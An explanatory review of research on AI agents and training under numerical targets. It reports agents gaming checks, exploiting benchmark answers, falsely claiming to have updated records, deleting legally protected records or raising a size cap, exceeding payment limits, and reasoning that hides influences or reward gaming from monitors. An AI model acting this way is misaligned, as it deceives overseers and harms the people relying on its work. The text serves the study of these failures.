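Li and colleagues later showed each model the records of its own misconduct, described as the work of "an AI agent", and asked it to judge them. The models condemned 258 of the 363 runs (71%), so most of the misconduct did not happen because a model lacked the relevant ethical standard. But the question drew the models' attention to possible misconduct, and they may not have recognised the problem while they were working.

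Models are less reliable when asked directly about their own conduct. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The tasks were also different, so the way AISI asked may not be the only reason for the lower figure.

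### How much of this was due to the target?

ODCV-Bench can't show how much misconduct the KPI caused, because both versions of every job include a KPI. Even without a KPI, an agent might have skipped the drivers' rest because people urgently needed the vaccines.

Some of the instructions also pointed out how to cheat. In the delivery job, Li and colleagues told the agent that the compliance check looked only for entries in the rest log and did not test whether they were true. An agent could easily take this as a hint, so the results are better evidence of what agents do when they know a check is weak than of how often they would look for a weakness themselves.

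The model GPT-5.1-Chat graded all the runs, including its own. Three other models agreed with it in 88% to 94% of cases on whether misconduct was serious. It graded its own runs more harshly than they did, so favouritism is unlikely, but the models could share the same mistakes. Each model did each version of a job only once, so a single job changes its misconduct rate for that version by about 2.5 percentage points.

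*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a target. Its agents earn points, called karma, by choosing memes to post in online communities. Some of the memes are abusive or present false claims as fact. In one experiment, the researchers gave three models the same 33 events to post about and changed one part of the instructions at a time.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
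|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to maximise karma | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Add threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Double the karma target, with no penalty for missing it | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Remove the agent from the simulation if it misses the doubled target | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |

Only the penalty clearly increased harmful choices, which fits the distinction between a measure and a hard target. But the intervals are wide, so a higher target could have had a modest effect that this experiment did not detect. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, a higher target alone raised harmful choices by 9.3 points, and a higher target with the penalty raised them by 29.3 points.

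Posting harmful memes was a poor way to reach the target. Suppose a harmless meme and a harmful one each have a base value of 100, and the agent posts them in suitable communities. The harmless one earns 600 karma. The harmful one also earns 600 if it stays up, but moderators remove it 30% of the time, and the agent then loses 400. On average it earns 0.7 × 600 − 0.3 × 400 = 300. English hospitals improved their figures by keeping patients waiting in ambulances, whereas these agents did harm and could expect a worse score. They seem to have assumed that offensive content would be popular enough to justify the risk.

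Pressure also made the problem harder to detect from the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers showed models 92 of the harmful memes in isolation, the models classified 81 as harmful. Agents under the full pressure mentioned harm or risk for only 49 of the same memes.

*PropensityBench* (2025) applied six kinds of pressure at different strengths while agents chose between safe and harmful tools. Some models that were fairly safe without pressure became much riskier under it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% on the measure of harmful choices. As in ODCV-Bench, a model's capability was a poor predictor of how safely it behaved.

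### Small payments that add up

A group of agents can break a limit even when each follows its own rules. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company whose AI agents compensate unhappy customers. Five agents, with roles such as support and billing, deal with the same customer in turn. Each can make small payments without approval, and a finance agent reviews larger ones. Company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, and every agent can look up what the customer has already received.

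Suppose three agents may each pay a customer up to $15 without approval. If all three pay $15, none has exceeded its own limit, but the customer has received $45. In the experiment, payments that were each permitted added up to more than the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%). All ten models tested exceeded the cap at least once, and five did so in every run. Under stronger pressure to perform, agents made larger payments and checked the customer's history less often.

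American power stations with tall chimneys similarly met their local limits without reducing total emissions. Their owners did so on purpose, but the AI agents may just have failed to check what the others had paid. The researchers call this "KPI gaming", which may suggest more intent than there was.

Congress later closed the chimney loophole by capping total sulphur emissions. Ma and colleagues also changed the system rather than the individual agents. One AI system found the cause of the failure in the company's records, a second changed the company's procedures, and a third reviewed the changes. In 20 new runs, no customer received more than the $40 cap. This is unlikely to be luck, because even the two most careful models had broken the cap in two of their six runs. But a new audit reported other possible problems in nine of the 20 runs, and it is unclear whether the repair caused them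 or they already existed.

### Rates in the newest models

Most of the models in ODCV-Bench are now out of date. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 newer models in simulated versions of common business software. It found a violation in 918 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (40%). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest violation rates, at 22% to 24%, and Kimi K3 had the highest, at 55%.

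These tasks test whether agents make false claims, reveal confidential data or believe misleading text planted in the company's records. They do not set a KPI. The most common violation was a false claim, often that the agent had updated a record when the system had refused the change. Agents therefore misreport their work even without a numerical target, which is another reason not to attribute every violation in ODCV-Bench to the KPI.

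A low violation rate can also mean that an agent did very little. Nova Pro was among the four models with the lowest violation rates, but it completed the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs, fewer than any other model. Violation rate alone would therefore be a poor target for a company to use when choosing agents.

An agent can also reach a benchmark score without doing the intended work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing benchmark runs for evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test. The largest score changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, where agents often found the reference solution in the project's history.

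| Developer | Older model | Peak | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The newest models had passed a slightly different set of problems, but this explains little of the fall. On the 36 problems that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. More importantly, test conditions such as internet access were not the same for all the models, so differences between the models may not explain the whole fall. But on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 exploited one problem and Fable 5.1 exploited two.

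The rates from ODCV-Bench and these two newer studies can't be compared directly because they measure different kinds of conduct as shares of different totals.

| Source | What counts | Share of what | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Serious misconduct under a KPI | All valid runs | 1.3% to 71.4% |
| Sadon and colleagues | False claims, leaks, following planted text and similar faults | Runs that produced an answer | 22% to 55% |
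| Luo and colleagues, on SWE-Bench Pro | Deliberately exploiting the test | Problems that the models passed | 0% to 73% |

GPT-6 Astra's rate of rule-breaking was 0% in the SWE-Bench Pro study and 22% in the business software, while Claude Fable 5.1's rates were 11% and 38%. These results are compatible because a model can stop looking up answers to programming problems and still give a customer a confidential score.

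The rules for grading also affect the results. When Sadon and colleagues decided how to treat some unclear cases, Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 17% to 22%. Studies also differ on whether misconduct has to be deliberate. Luo and colleagues require evidence of intent unless the act is deceptive in itself, while AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive anyone.

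### Persistence and a user who asks questions

Developers often instruct agents to keep working until a task is complete, and training can have the same effect. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how such instructions affect agents that cannot finish without breaking a documented rule. In one of their three tasks, the agent has a hard numerical target: it must bring a store of records under a size cap. Deleting every record it is allowed to delete is not enough, and the rest are under a legal hold, so the agent should stop and report the problem.

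To make agents persistent, the researchers told them to see the task through and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. The researchers also simulated users who responded each time an agent finished a step. The table shows how often three open models broke a rule.

| Condition | All three tasks | Storage cap only |
|---|---|---|
| No added persistence, no user | 38.9% | 18.8% |
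| Persistence, no user | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| Persistence, silent user | 47.2% | 37.5% |
| Persistence, user who expresses trust | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Persistence, user who asks questions | 41.7% | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, broke a rule in 27% of runs with the added persistence and in none without it. Some agents facing the storage cap deleted the protected records, while others tampered with the cap by raising it.

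The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, but never mentioned safety. With this user, violations fell almost to the level seen without the added persistence. Most of this reduction also occurred with a silent user, when the agent only received a notice that the user had not responded. In every condition with a user, the agent also had to pause for approval before its first change, although this step did not block violations. Much of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent. The questions clearly helped further only with the storage cap, where violations fell from 37.5% with a silent user to 20.8%. Expressing trust removed nearly all of the benefit of having a user.

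Telling agents to be less persistent would make them solve fewer problems. On a separate set of difficult problems, persistent agents submitted a valid solution in 79% of runs, compared with 60% for the others. The questioning user did not measurably reduce performance on those problems.

Few people want to question an agent after every step, so Lee and colleagues also tried telling agents to note the basis for each decision. In a test on three models, this instruction reduced the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% without a user, while a user who asked questions reduced it to 25.0%. One of the models kept the notes every time but broke the rules as often as before.

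### Where the rule appears

Stating a rule in the task instructions made a much larger difference. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models 97 workplace tasks in which the goal conflicted with a rule. Sometimes the rule was in an internal document the agent had to consult, and sometimes the user stated the same rule when assigning the task.

| | Rule in an internal document | Rule stated by the user |
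|---|---|---|
| Without persistence | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| With persistence | 43.6% | 8.5% |

In 98% of those violations with persistence, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used the tools for the job, so the agents had not simply missed the rules in the documents. Agents seem to give more weight to what a user tells them than to a company's written procedures.

An employer who sets an agent a target should therefore state the limits in the same message. The agent may still break them. The delivery agents in ODCV-Bench broke a safety rule in their instructions, although that rule was a general requirement to follow safety regulations, and the agents also had a KPI and a warning of large financial penalties.

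### Keeping pressure away from decisions

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (March 2026), Jiang and Tang tried to separate an agent's decisions from the pressure on it. In one of their tasks, a traveller needs to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the rules forbid flying and every train arrives too late. An ordinary agent reads the urgent messages and sees each failed search while it decides what to do. In the redesigned system, the part that plans the trip does not receive these signals directly.

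The table gives the share of safety checks that each agent passed under high pressure.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Rules repeated prominently | Agent reviews its own plan | Pressure kept from the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | not reported | not reported | 56% |

Keeping pressure away from the planner clearly helped only Gemini. Even the redesigned agents passed far fewer checks than ordinary Gemini and GPT-4o agents had under low pressure, when they passed about 70%. Asking an agent to review its own plan did not help, and Jiang and Tang found that GPT-4o used the review to write more elaborate excuses. These models are now old, and nobody has shown that newer ones respond the same way.

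### Penalties and better tests

Chinese mayors falsified fewer birth figures when an audit was more likely, but a greater risk of punishment did not restrain the agents in MemeEconomy. When Sakib and colleagues raised the chance that moderators would remove a harmful post from 30% to 50%, the share of harmful choices under full pressure hardly changed, from 40.4% to 42.6%. Harmful posts were already not worth the risk at 30%, so the agents were probably not weighing that risk carefully to begin with.

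The researchers also report that agents made harmful choices 63% of the time just after a removal, compared with 35% after a round without one. This difference doesn't show that removals encouraged harmful choices, because moderators mostly removed harmful posts, so agents that had just lost a post were more likely to be ones that often chose harmful memes anyway.

Repairing the test itself can work better, if the repair blocks every way to exploit the test. Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark problems that agents had been exploiting. Blocking the method an agent had used was not always enough, because another method could still reach the same hidden answers. They therefore ran new agents on each repaired problem and checked how those agents passed. After the final repairs, no agent reached the hidden answers, and every pass was legitimate.

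## What happens when an AI system is trained under a numerical limit?

The agents in the previous section received their targets in their instructions. Developers also use numbers during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a system's attempts at a task, and each score makes similar behaviour more or less likely in future. If a system finds a way to game the score during training, it may keep behaving that way afterwards, even without a target.

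### A penalty that rises when the system breaks the limit

A developer could simply subtract something from the reward for every breach of a limit, but would have to guess how much. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids the guess by counting two things separately: a reward for doing the task, and a cost, such as one point per collision. In the usual form, which Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, the system should earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays at or below a threshold d. A common method trains it on the single score

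R − λ(C − d),

where R is the expected reward, C is the expected cost and λ is the weight of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weight grows while the system exceeds its cost budget, so the penalty for unsafe behaviour gets stronger. When the cost falls below the limit, the weight falls again. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this rise and fall in a language model trained to be helpful under a limit on harmful answers.

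Suppose a delivery robot is allowed an average of two collisions per trip. A fast route earns 10 and causes five collisions, while a slow route earns 6 and causes one. If λ is the weight on collisions, the routes are worth 10 − 5λ and 6 − λ, apart from the constant λd, so the fast route is better while λ is below 1. But the fast route breaks the limit, so λ rises past 1 and the robot switches to the slow route. λ then falls because the robot is within the limit. Training can settle at λ = 1, with the robot taking the fast route on a quarter of its trips. It then averages exactly two collisions per trip, although a quarter of its trips have five.

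A limit on expected cost restrains the average, not each individual case. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the usual method because it guarantees safety only on average over training. The paper's own method applies a fixed penalty only above the threshold, but this also limits the expected cost rather than the cost of each answer. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods of safe training and found that none was best on every task.

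All these methods protect only against harms that the cost function measures, so any other damage a robot does doesn't count toward the limit. In CRAX, the cost function measures events such as hitting an obstacle, breaking a speed limit and touching the ground with a leg that should stay raised.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of a system that fails to count a harm. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. An unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the permitted cost is 0. The system chooses its actions using a learned model of costs, but the model's data did not include the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Measurements of the real cost show a breach every time, so the weight of the penalty keeps rising. But the penalty is that weight multiplied by the predicted cost, so it stays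 at zero and the system keeps choosing the unsafe action.

### A cleaning robot and a hard cap

A limit can work very well if the quantity it caps includes every way of cheating. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a robot that moves around a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that can't detect dirt under a rug, so covering a patch earns as much as removing it and takes less work.

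The first robot trained on the sensor's reward alone. In its final run, it covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei trained a second robot with penalties for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end. It covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The sensor gave both robots the same final score.

The second robot did better partly because of the penalty and partly because Osei gave it examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote these examples, and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the first. Osei reports that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but its final run had a cost of 1 without any covering, so it must have picked up a third patch and never delivered it. It may just have run out of time.

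The more important result is a proof. Every patch that the sensor no longer sees is in the bin, under a rug or still with the robot, and the cost counts the last two. So

patches gone from view = patches delivered + cost.

For the second robot, this is 3 = 2 + 1. If a rule kept the cost from exceeding 1, and all four patches had gone from view, at least three would be in the bin. A cap on the cost therefore sets an exact limit on how far the sensor can overstate the robot's work in every run, not only on average.

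Osei proved this guarantee but did not train a robot under a hard cap. The experiments used a fixed penalty and one grid layout. The proof also assumes that the cost covers every way to fool the sensor, so the equation would no longer hold if the robot could push dirt into the next room. A robot that leaves all the dirt in place satisfies any cap, so the reward still has to get it to clean.

### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

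The most common numerical limits in language model training are probably those on the length of a model's chain of thought. Each token, a word or piece of a word, takes computing time, so developers have a good reason to prefer short reasoning. But people, or another AI system acting as a monitor, can also read the reasoning for signs that something has gone wrong, and a length limit does not account for this use.

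Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three different reward rules:

- A hard cut-off stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. It earns 1 if the text so far contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so reasoning that already fits has no reason to get shorter.
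- A stated length appears in the prompt, for example "Think for 1,000 tokens." The model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for each token above or below that length.
- The third rule rewards the model for being shorter than its other attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the first earns a bonus, the second earns nothing extra and the third loses as much as the first gained. A wrong answer never earns the bonus.

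The third rule has no natural stopping point, because the shortest correct attempt earns a bonus however short the reasoning has already become.

### A poorer guide to the model's decisions

To find out how well the reasoning explained a model's decisions, the researchers asked other models to predict its answer to a related question, such as one about a patient with a single characteristic changed. The other models predicted the answer once without seeing the original reasoning and once with it. For the original Olmo3-7B model, 64.2% of predictions were right without the reasoning and 77.9% with it, so the reasoning removed 13.7 of the 35.8 percentage points of error, or 38%. After the model was trained with a stated length and asked for 1,000 tokens, its reasoning removed only 21% of the error.

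By this measure, the reasoning became a significantly poorer guide in 11 of 15 settings.

| Reward rule | Settings with a loss | Settings with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 1 | 2 |
| Stated length | 8 | 1 |
| Shorter than other attempts | 2 | 1 |

The table favours the hard cut-off, but there are few independent tests. The nine settings with a stated length come from only three trained models, each asked for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

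Reasoning became much shorter in some of the settings with no loss. The cut-off shortened it by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B. Rewarding the shorter attempts shortened it by 65% on Qwen3-8B, and the reasoning became a slightly better guide, removing 33% of the error instead of 30%. The fourth setting also used Qwen3-8B, with a stated length of 512 tokens, so the model seems to matter as well as the rule.

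In eight of the 11 settings, more than half of the loss came from inconsistent answers rather than missing explanations. The trained models more often gave different answers when they received the same question again, and no explanation can help anyone predict an answer that varies at random.

The clearest example is the task of predicting whether a patient has diabetes. The original Olmo3-7B relied on blood glucose, answering yes for every patient with a diabetic level and no for 99% of the others. After training with a stated length, it answered yes in 91% of its attempts for diabetic levels, about half for borderline levels and a quarter for normal levels. It still described glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

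Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same problems without a length limit. Some of the inconsistency could therefore come from the maths training itself.

### Signs of outside influence

The reasoning was better at revealing when something had improperly influenced an answer. One test included information about a user's opinions, and another added a misleading sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong answer. A monitor then read only the reasoning and judged whether the addition had influenced the model.

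The monitor's score for users' opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The score for the medical questions usually fell by 0.1 or less, but with a stated length of 512 tokens it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, for example from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The fall in the monitor's score depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not simply on how short it was. At the 512-token setting, Olmo3-7B wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after training with the cut-off, but the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo3-7B and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B.

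Under heavy compression, the misleading sentence's influence became harder to detect in the reasoning in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested wrong answer at 512 tokens, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the sentence in 40% of cases, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B instead mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. These cases rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that only searched for a mention of the sentence would wrongly count such responses as honest.

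Training also made some models easier to mislead. The claim about what most doctors choose originally raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the wrong answer by 25 percentage points, and by 39 points after training that rewarded its shorter attempts. This can happen even when the claim's influence is visible in the model's reasoning.

### Reasoning in Chinese to avoid a word count

A limit on length can also fail to reduce computation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Matt MacDermott and colleagues penalised models for the number of words in their reasoning. The models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

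The count probably failed because programs usually separate words at spaces, and Chinese is written without them. "The patient's blood sugar is high, so the answer is diabetes" counts as 11 words in English but can count as one in Chinese. The model still has to produce every character, so the recorded length falls much more than the computing time. Soviet nail factories similarly changed the size of their nails to suit the unit in their target.

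Counting tokens would close this loophole, because tokens are much closer to what the developer pays for. A model could still save tokens by writing in shorthand that people find hard to follow. The switch to Chinese did not necessarily hide anything, since a monitor that knows Chinese can read it. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect of the penalty on monitoring.

### Why the results conflict

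Other research on monitoring is less reassuring. Max Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this in toy tasks. Another paper states the same conclusion in its title, *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Melody Guan and colleagues, found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and listed length penalties among the reasons to expect monitoring to get worse. But the finding about longer reasoning does not by itself show how training with a length penalty will affect monitoring.

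*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that allowing longer texts during training may reduce this gain, even when it improves performance.

These findings can all be correct, because monitors look for different things. One sentence can be enough to disclose that a user's opinion influenced a model's answer, and that sentence may remain even when the text is heavily shortened. A full explanation of a difficult diagnosis may need thousands of tokens. The effect of a limit should therefore depend on how much a monitor needs to read and how far the limit shortens the text.

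These results do not show what happens on long agent tasks, where monitoring matters most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test this, because even models several times larger than theirs could not complete the tasks reliably. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives other reasons to expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. Stronger models can solve more problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write.

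Penalising the content of a model's reasoning is different from limiting its length, because the model can learn to hide misconduct instead of stopping it.

### Equal error rates that hide a subgroup

A developer may also set limits on how unfair a system can be. For example, a system that screens job applicants might have to make mistakes equally often for men and women, and equally often for two racial groups. In the invented example below, every applicant is qualified, and the table shows how many the system wrongly rejects.

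| | Race A | Race B | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 of 400 (23%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 104 of 520 (20%) |
| Women | 12 of 120 (10%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| Both sexes | 104 of 520 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 136 of 680 (20%) |

The system satisfies both limits exactly, with an error rate of 20% for men, for women and for each race. But it rejects half of the qualified women of race B. Low error rates for other women and for men of race B offset this in the overall rates for women and for race B. Training may push a system towards such a result if concentrating mistakes on a small group is the easiest way to satisfy the limits.

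Michael Kearns and colleagues set out this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). They took the name from gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Their remedy is a contest between two programs. An auditor searches for the subgroup whose treatment breaks the fairness limit by the most, and a learner changes the system to reduce that breach while keeping it as accurate as possible. The two repeat these steps until they approach the best solution that treats all subgroups fairly.

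Finding a subgroup that the system treats badly is the hard part. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, each of which a group can include, exclude or ignore, produce more than 59,000 possible subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is about as hard as finding a rule that predicts the system's decisions slightly better than chance. The two problems are linked because a good predictor of rejection, such as "women of race B", also describes a group that the system rejects unusually often. No fast method exists for the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often work.

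Later work suggests the problem is common. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments from 2019 showed that widely used fairness methods often satisfied the limits for separate groups while treating combined groups very unequally.

Subgroup checks are therefore a clear improvement on checking sex and race separately, but error rates in very small groups vary a lot by chance, so an auditor that searches thousands of them will raise some false alarms. The auditor also can't find a group defined by something nobody recorded, such as a disability.

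### Penalties that apply only to long answers

A penalty on every token can make a model worse at its task. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which a small model earned 1 for a correct answer to a school maths problem and lost 0.005 for each token. Its average answer shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.147), because the reduction in the token penalty outweighed the loss in accuracy.

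*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) penalises only answers above a target length. The penalty's weight rises when the average answer is longer than the target and falls when it is shorter. Correct answers start with a score of 1 and wrong ones with −1, the lowest possible score. At the maximum weight, a correct answer three times as long as the target therefore scores no better than a wrong one.

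| Model and target | Change in length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 4,000 tokens | −63% | 33.1% | 33.9% |
| Larger model, 12,000 tokens | −26% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
| Larger model, 8,000 tokens | −38% | 75.5% | 70.1% |

The smaller model had evidently been writing far more than it needed. The larger one lost little accuracy under the loose target but over five points under the strict one. With the strict target, a fixed penalty gave 69.9% accuracy, almost the same as the adjustable one, so the target mattered more than how the penalty's weight changed.

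A penalty that doesn't apply to short answers avoids pointless pressure, which may be why the hard cut-off did comparatively well in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests. But the reasoning can still become harder to monitor, as Kaufmann and colleagues found when they also penalised only reasoning above a threshold.

### Outcomes kept out of training

A developer can detect some displacement by measuring results that the reward does not include. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for models with shortened reasoning. After one version of Qwen3-8B was trained to follow a stated length, the share of safe responses it gave to 400 harmful requests fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. The same model got better at answering questions in many languages and at recognising questions it could not answer, so a developer who checked only those abilities would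 have missed the drop in safety.

Brevity itself may be part of the problem. Adding "Be concise." to the original model's instructions, with no further training, reduced safe responses to 63.0%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a training method that accounted for both safety and length. It shortened reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning tests, and 65.0% of Qwen3-8B's responses to the harmful requests were still safe. On two other models, safety improved. This shows that shorter reasoning need not make a model less safe. But once safety is part of training, a similar safety test is no longer an independent check, because the model may have learned to do well on that kind of test, so the developer needs to keep a different set of results out of training.

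### Telling the model what the reward favours

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to discover a mistake in its reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) asked models to write within a word limit but rewarded them only for exceeding it. By the end of training, nearly all their answers were too long, and some were three times the limit. Yet in their reasoning, the models mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. Across this and two other tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the answers in which models gamed the reward.

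The researchers then used a language model to infer what the reward favoured from examples of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. They added the resulting description to the prompts during training. The real reward began to appear in the models' reasoning, and the monitor's scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The description makes the gaming easier to notice, but the developer still has to correct the reward to stop it.
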